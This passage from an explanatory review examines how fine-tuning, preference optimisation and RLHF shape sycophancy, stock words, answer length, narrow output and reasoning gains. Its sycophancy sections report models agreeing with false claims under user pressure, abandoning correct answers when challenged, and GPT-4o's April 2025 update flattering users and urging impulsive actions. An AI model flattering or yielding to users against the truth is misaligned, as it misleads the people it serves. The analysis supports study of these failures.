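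They also asked the instruction-tuned models about 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Further supervised training mostly fixed this. The new examples paired true and false claims with users who agreed or disagreed at random, so the user's opinion gave no clue to the right answer. After 1,000 training steps, the larger models rejected the false sums almost perfectly whatever the user said, but the smallest model accepted all of them. On the opinion questions, agreement fell by between 4.7% and 10.0%. SFT can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the examples.

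### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from the labels. The regression was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

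Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, though not always the strongest. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can amplify even an effect of that size. A Bradley-Terry reward model that reproduced a 56–44 split would score the agreeing answer about 0.24 higher. If the starting policy agreed 30% of the time, the ideal policy would agree 41% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 83% at $\beta = 10$.

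The same regression showed that raters also favoured truthful answers. When a user is wrong, an answer that agrees with them is false, so the regression doesn't show whether raters would prefer it to a correction. The researchers therefore wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a sycophantic answer and a correction with an explanation. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

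These crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no opinion to defend. Some of their errors may have had nothing to do with a preference for agreement. The sycophantic answers were written to persuade, and a rater who can't check the facts may believe them. Better-informed raters would help with that problem, but they would help less if raters choose validation because it seems kinder, or because they are under strain, as in the rater-state hypothesis.

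Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because these raters may believe the misconceptions in their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. The conjecture would apply to thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT, where the rater is always the user.

Sycophancy also extends beyond factual errors. Yao and colleagues describe ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues for social sycophancy, meaning excessive care to protect the user's self-image. Across 11 models, social sycophancy was on average 45 percentage points more common than in human answers. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets reward socially sycophantic answers.

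### Do reward models score agreement higher?

Sharma and colleagues evaluated the misconception answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a difference in polish, because the bare corrections gave no details, while the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates as the one another reward model scored highest. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic answer usually scored lower, although on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

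Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on many more prompts. They used questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set in which the user either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses by telling the model in the system prompt to support the user's stance and never correct it, and 64 correcting responses by telling it to put factual accuracy first.

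Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. All three had been trained on human comparisons. On most prompts, correction received a higher average score than agreement. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a share that was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Because the responses were written to order, the two groups may differ in more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing responses may sound more encouraging, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. About a fifth of their prompts also use a template in which the user suggests the *correct* answer, so any tilt towards agreement on those prompts would be a tilt towards the truth. The template can't explain the whole result, because the tilt was at least as common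 on the prompts where users challenged an answer, which don't use it.

Their theory identifies which comparisons in the training data could produce such gaps. With unlimited data and a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly, the average gap between agreement and correction equals

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is a random agreeing response and $y_0$ a random correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing responses have no effect on it. Because of the logarithm, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction. Counting how often raters choose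 agreement may therefore give the wrong sign for the reward gap.

### Does optimisation amplify it?

The covariance theorem predicts that optimisation makes agreement more common on prompts where agreement correlates with high reward, and less common where it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-$n$ sampling. They divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap, sampled $n$ answers to each prompt from a different model (a fine-tuned Llama 3), and kept the one with the highest reward. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

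This partly answers the worry about using responses written on instruction, because gaps measured on those responses predicted what happened to answers the second model gave without such instructions. But the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, so the test doesn't show what effect a different reward would have.

They also compared the fine-tuned Llama 3 with a version that had gone through PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic. Comparing two whole checkpoints can't isolate the effect of the reward. The measured reward gaps don't predict an overall rise by themselves, because they favoured correction on most prompts. A rise would require larger changes on the minority of prompts where they favoured agreement, or some influence other than the measured rewards.

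Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they used it to select the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, the selected responses adopted users' wrong answers and repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's RL training, however, repeated mistakes became more common, as did biased feedback on users' arguments. The two experiments used the same reward model but started from different models, and RL added its own mix of prompts. Either difference could explain why repeated mistakes fell in one and rose in the other.

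One comparison in their paper changed only the reward. The researchers added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, then had the same reward model score the same sampled answers. This version consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original. So even on the tests where the original reward reduced sycophancy overall, it left some that a better reward would have removed.

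The starting policy limited what any reward could do. In another test, the researchers drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers still selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

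Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. The reward is therefore partly responsible for its persistence, though not for its origin.

A penalty can change the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction that stops amplification on a prompt subtracts a fixed amount from every agreeing response:

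$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

$m_1$ is the average value of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing responses from the starting policy, and $m_0$ is the average among correcting responses. In the muscle-and-fat example, where agreement scores 1 and correction 0, this gives $\lambda = 1$, which cancels the difference in score and leaves agreement at its original 30%. They have not trained a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

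### Which stage adds it in open models?

Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy at each available training stage in five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted how often a model changes its answer. That count depends on how strongly a suggestion moves the model, but also on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. To separate the two, they read off the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions and calculated

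$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

where $a$ is the model's own answer, $x$ is the answer that the user suggests, and $p_0$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities without and with the suggestion. The first term is the model's original lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as that lead.

In an invented example, a base model gives the right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 10%, a lead of about 2.1 when measured as the natural log of their ratio. After further training, the figures are 98% and 0.5%, a lead of about 5.3. If pressure from the user reduces both leads by 3, the first model changes its answer and the second doesn't, although both were influenced equally. In the experiments, training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, so a model could change its answers less often without being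 any less influenced by the user.

The results differed sharply between suggestions placed before the question and objections raised after the model had answered.

| User's message | Base models | Models after further training |
|---|---|---|
| A claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B" | Already move towards the claim, and further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger | Almost the same ranking of sources; larger differences in three families |
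| "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after a correct answer | Mostly keep the answer, giving up at most 20% in nearly every group of questions | Released models give up more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest |
| "I think the answer is B" after a correct answer | Mistral keeps its firmest answers; Llama 3.1 gives up about half at every level of firmness | Give up 61–100% overall |

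Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that giving in to an objection comes from later training. However, merely mentioning a letter ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of the apparent deference in base models is priming. Deferring to a professor is also often reasonable. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the user's opinion shifted the answer by two to four more units of log-odds than a bare mention did, compared with about one in the base models. Later training therefore amplified deference in those families, even if it didn't create it.

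After SFT, the models already often gave in when asked "Are you sure?" Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT and less often after DPO. OLMo 2 gave in more often after SFT, more often again after DPO, and most often in the final model. Neither pipeline includes RLHF in the strict sense, since the last stage of both is RLVR. These models can therefore learn to give in without RL against a model of human preferences, but the results don't show how much that kind of RL would have added.

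Other recent studies disagree about where sycophancy originates. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, and Gupta and colleagues (2026), who concluded that base models "barely cave". They also cite SYCON Bench (2025), in which Hong and colleagues tested 17 models and found that alignment tuning made models give in more under repeated pressure, while larger size and training for reasoning made them give in less. The studies put base models into conversations in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

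Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophantic agreement emerged in Olmo 3 at the DPO stage. Starting from the 7B SFT checkpoint, they replaced DPO with each of six other methods in turn, all of which also contrast good answers with bad ones. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the cause isn't specific to DPO's formula.

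The training pairs didn't obviously reward agreement either. Blank and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to find the pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect, although the same technique reduced other behaviours. They attribute the sycophancy to the model that wrote the preferred answers, whose agreeableness can pass to the model being trained through text that looks neutral. As with the political leanings in the distillation experiment described earlier, reading the data would not have revealed the source. In a more general preference dataset, however, selecting pairs for sycophancy did make the resulting models more sycophantic.

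### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised them extravagantly. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

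In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while adjusting the model's default personality. A longer post on 2 May described several changes made together, including ways to use more feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

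Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 1.5 points lower on clicks. The candid answer leads by 0.25 points overall if the primary signal has 70% of the weight and clicks have 30%, but equal weights put the flattering answer ahead by 0.25, so optimisation favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the real numbers.

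OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial on its own, so the fault may have lain in their combination. Neither post reports a test that removed one change at a time, such as a run without the clicks or with the primary signal at its old weight. OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy, and neither post gives its rate before and after the update.

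The posts contain other suggestive evidence. In a trial before release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. This fits the idea that users' approval is a poor guide to whether a model is too agreeable. The system prompt change reduced much of the problem before the rollback, but that doesn't identify the cause, because a prompt can suppress behaviour that came from training.

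### How much of the claim holds up?

The answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. There is good reason to suspect RL when a chatbot overpraises people's work. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback as its RL progressed, and OpenAI, which had every training record, attributes GPT-4o's flattery to its own reward signals. When small open models abandon an answer after being asked "Are you sure?", it makes more sense to suspect SFT and preference tuning first. The tendency to follow a claim in the prompt is partly present before either of those stages.

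Claims about the effect of a particular reward still rest mainly on best-of-n sampling, where a reward that favours agreement does select more responses that agree with the user. None of these studies used RL to train two otherwise identical policies on rewards that differed only in how they scored agreement. RLHF is most plausible as an explanation for the kind of sycophancy the friend blames on it, praise for a mediocre poem, but establishing that it caused the praise would require running that experiment on that chatbot.

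## Does reward explain stock words, long answers and repetitive output?

Claims about style are easier to test than claims about sycophancy, because a program can count words and measure length, but someone has to judge whether an answer flatters the user. Developers can also search their training data for a specific word, as OpenAI did after its models began to mention goblins far too often.

### The goblin investigation

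In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors to a reward for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. It says the habit started with GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few of the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4.

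The 175% figure is the increase in ChatGPT's use of the word between two releases. OpenAI doesn't give the absolute rate, so the increase could be, for example, from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4 to 11 per thousand.

Where the goblins appeared was more informative. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the concentration doesn't yet point to a reward, because Nerdy also had its own system prompt, which asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension through playful language. A model given those instructions might mention goblins whatever its training had rewarded, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explains the quirk.

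The prompt could account for a jump as large as the original one. At the rates above, if Nerdy's share of ChatGPT's responses rose from zero to 2.5%, total mentions would nearly triple without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI hasn't published how that share changed over time.

The evidence that a reward contributed comes from the training runs. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher. Comparing outputs for the same task controls for the possibility that some tasks might both lead to goblins and earn high scores. But an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI designed this reward to encourage playfulness. The reward may not have depended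 on the word itself, since by the covariance formula a correlation between the two would have been enough to make goblins more common. Replacing the goblin with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself affected the score, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the score differences.

OpenAI also tracked both words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present. Neither the prompt nor a change in users' habits can explain a rise measured this way. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. An update that made the words more likely in general would multiply both rates by a similar factor, but so would any cause that acted on both conditions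 directly, such as a second reward that also favoured creature metaphors. The comparison lacks a control run from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward. If mentions without the prompt stayed flat in that run, transfer would be the best explanation.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such a control is feasible. In its experiments, traits passed from a judge model to the policy through the judge's scores alone. To test the cause, the researchers scored every response with two judges and split the reward into the mean of the two scores, $c$, and half the difference between them, $s$. They then trained on

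$$r = c + \alpha s$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives back the original reward. With $\alpha = 0$, the policy still learned the required format and still moved away from its starting point, but it no longer acquired the trait. The part they had removed made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. A slight tilt towards goblins in the Nerdy scores could therefore have mattered. The equivalent test for OpenAI would be to remove only the part of the reward that tracks creature words and keep the rest.

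Supervised fine-tuning also played a part. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in rollouts. Some rollouts are then used for SFT, which makes the model more likely to mention goblins and gives any later RL more of them to reinforce. In such a loop, each stage amplifies what the other passed on, so it makes little sense to ask whether RL or SFT caused the result. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were or how many came from rollouts, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong the loop was.

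OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop came from removing the personality's prompt, since retiring a personality doesn't change what the model has learned. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the reward, the SFT examples or both could have caused the increase. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

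OpenAI has since removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. Because it made both changes, the absence of goblins from a later model's output won't show which one mattered.

The investigation also doesn't explain why the word was "goblin". A reward reinforces what the policy already produces, so goblins must have appeared in some playful answers before the Nerdy reward could favour them. They could have come from pretraining text, earlier SFT examples or chance early in a run, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The evidence suggests that the Nerdy reward was probably a cause of the word's spread, but its origin is still unknown.

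### "Delve" and other overused words

Readers had noticed long before the goblins that chatbots overuse words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", especially in scientific prose. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that learning from human feedback could be a primary source of this overuse. They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the finished assistant, continue each abstract from its first half.

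"Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the assistant's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, but the base model's rate represents only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words, so the ratio is very uncertain. "Radar" was also on the list of words the assistant used more, because several of the abstracts were about radar. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

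The two versions differ by everything Meta did after pretraining, including SFT. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to produce overused words. SFT is also a serious possibility, since example answers written by another model can pass on that model's vocabulary. Even if Juzek and Ward are right, the feedback stage of Llama 3 used DPO, which isn't RL in the strict sense.

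The researchers then tested whether raters like these words. Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of versions of similar length, one with many of the words that had increased in use and one with few. They left out versions containing "delve" or any of 20 other words that readers have come to dislike. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. After strict exclusions for inattention, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of the words.

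A test that treats every rating as independent finds this preference significant. But there were only 30 pairs, and each participant rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts an even split within the margin of error. (The paper reports a highly significant result for this model, but the comparison there is with a preference of zero, not 50%.)

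The preference is also very small compared with the effect it would have to explain. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. Under the ideal formula, making a word 29 times as frequent, as happened with "underscore", requires a $\beta\Delta$ of about 3.4, so $\beta$ would have to be around 35. It would have to be even higher because the preferred abstracts contained several such words, and each accounts for only part of the gap. Unless the optimisation was extremely strong, training must have exaggerated the raters' taste or some other step must have contributed.

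The raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Raters may therefore now dislike "nuanced", the word with the largest measured increase. Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out to participants. If so, the preferences of people recruited after chatbots became common are poor evidence of what the raters who shaped earlier models preferred.

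Other languages offer a further test. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) argues that if the preference arises in tuning, and the tuning data are mostly English, a model's favourite words in Korean should be translations of its favourite English words or Korean equivalents that are similarly formal.

### Long answers

The evidence that reward explains long answers is much stronger. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to questions, Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains better and worse answers that a language model was instructed to write.

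| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Comparisons that the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

To calculate the third row, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers, with hardly any improvement among answers of similar length.

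They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered nothing but length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer has the target length $L$. On WebGPT, language models acting as raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. These simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave even longer text than the policy did (141 tokens on average, against 118) and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

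The last two rows of the table suggest that the bias toward length came more from the reward model than from the human raters. Raters chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet length dominated the reward model's scores. During training, the reward models learned little from most comparisons and became confident mainly on those where raters had preferred the longer answer. They were also confidently wrong on many comparisons where raters had preferred the shorter one.

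Changes to PPO helped less. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty and a rule that dropped long rollouts. Several of these shortened the answers, but they always stayed longer than the SFT model's, and some runs failed to learn at all.

Changing the preference data could reverse the effect. The researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. On Stack, this policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the simulated raters preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. Both policies used the same starting model and algorithm, so the change in length is due to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Research on sycophancy lacks an experiment of this kind. Balancing did not work on every dataset, however. On WebGPT,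 it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62.

Later work isolates length by editing single answers. The researchers behind *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) padded concise answers with redundant phrases, kept everything else the same, and measured where reward models and people disagreed. They traced such biases to imbalances in the training data, and conclude that standard RLHF can magnify slight ones. Replacing the human raters doesn't necessarily help. As *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes, language models used as judges also prefer longer answers, and evaluators have developed length-controlled scoring to correct for this. (Reasoning models' outputs can grow during RL for different reasons, which a later section covers.)

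### Loss of variety

Current chatbots often set a story in a lighthouse when asked only to write one. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7B Olmo reasoning model. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and the name Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

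Researchers have long associated such narrowing with RLHF, sometimes wrongly, as with text-davinci-002. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts. One possible explanation is the algorithm, since the ideal policy can put nearly all its probability on whichever answer scores highest. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the narrowing to the preference data, arguing that raters systematically favour familiar text. They call this tendency typicality bias and report finding it in preference datasets.

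A small change to the ideal formula shows why this would matter. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality $u$ plus a bonus for being likely under the starting policy, $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta u(x,y)}$$

The bonus makes the most common of several equally good answers even more common, whereas without it they would keep their original proportions. For example, if three equally good openings for a story start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then at $\alpha\beta = 1$ squaring and rescaling turns these into about 66%, 24% and 11%. At $\alpha\beta = 4$ the first opening reaches 92%. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the bonus reflects what raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same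 point, and adds that raters favour likelier text even when the answers are matched for correctness.

Typicality bias can't be the only cause, because models also lose variety before any preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss in 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

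| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while imitating the reasoning traces of two other models. That step used no reward, except indirectly through DeepSeek R1, one of the two teachers. The RL-Zero models, made by applying RL directly to the base model, lost very little variety on average. But these results don't rule out RL as a cause of lost variety. The RL-Zero models had no reward for creative writing, and a model judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety.

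Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, whose output had already narrowed. It recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. SFT can therefore widen a model's output as well as narrow it. DPO then reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, which had little left. This may explain why earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages. For instance, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern in Olmo to the composition of the data, but Think and Instruct began SFT from different checkpoints, and no run changed the data alone.

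Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A base model that solves a problem half the time gives many different wrong answers, and a better model stops giving them. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a coding test, but 83% remained on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Stories have no correct answer, so they can't be filtered this way. Their variety fell by 63% in both Think and Instruct, while the judge preferred these models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

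Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data for the source of the lighthouse stories. Their 11 words occur in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels and 52.7 times in the post-training stories, but 2,428 times in the stories that the four chatbots wrote. The researchers conclude that the models don't simply reproduce the frequencies in their data. They speculate that Elias is what remains after later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the SFT stories.

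For DPO, the percentages cover only the preferred answer in each pair, so their rise is weaker evidence that preference training is responsible than it appears. If Elias is equally common in the rejected answers, the contrast between the two does not push the model towards the name. Overall frequency may also be the wrong comparison. Many of the training stories are fan fiction, whereas Hamilton and Mimno's prompts asked for a story and specified nothing else. Elias could be far more common among training stories written for such open requests. Sampling stories from Ai2's public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL would show at which stage the lighthouses appear.

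To restore variety without retraining, Zhang and colleagues also propose asking the model to state a probability distribution over possible answers. If this works, the missing variety was still in the model, and ordinary prompts failed to bring it out. Its success would not confirm that typicality bias caused the loss of variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers did about as well. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8B Llama model reached 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

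### Confident answers

Training that narrows a model's output can also make it overconfident. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Suppose a calibrated base model splits 70–30 between two answers to each of many questions. A typicality bonus with $\alpha\beta = 1$ would raise the more likely answer's probability to 84%, but that answer would still be right only 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers could also cause overconfidence, even without any bias in the raters. If a model can't distinguish the questions it gets wrong from those it gets right, its expected reward is highest when it always gives its most likely answer, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 100%.

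A confident tone is a separate matter, because a model can write "certainly" whatever probability it gives the answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues (2024) showing that language models seldom express uncertainty, and by Lovering and colleagues (2025) showing that their numerical estimates are poorly calibrated. Raters' preferences may plausibly explain the tone, because the raters behind HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected. But that result treats uncertainty and deflection as one feature, so the raters may have objected only to the deflection.

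## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning or make existing reasoning more likely?

Training that favours a model's most likely answers makes it more reliable where those answers are right, but it can also make rare correct answers even rarer. This trade-off is central to a dispute about reasoning models. RLVR raises scores on mathematics and coding tests (sometimes even when the rewards are random, as a later section describes). One camp attributes these gains to elicitation, meaning that training raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. The other holds that RLVR can also create capabilities, allowing a model to solve problems it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

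### Counting attempts

To compare the two explanations, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. With only one attempt, it would nearly always fail.

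A test score averages, across many problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, so which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt, RL raises the average score from 6% to 45%. With 64 attempts, the base model averages 86% and the trained model 50%.

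Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the 64 answers was right, so it doesn't measure how useful a model is.

### The case for elicitation

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other teams had trained by applying RL directly to those base models. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions solved more problems. The base models matched them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, and with further attempts solved more problems on every benchmark. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained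 version at 128 attempts.

On AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems that the 7B model almost always solved and the number that it never solved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain the crossing curves by this kind of polarisation, as in the two-problem example.

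Coding gave the same pattern. This is important because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. (The starting models for coding were not base models, however. They had already been through instruction tuning or had learned from another model's reasoning.)

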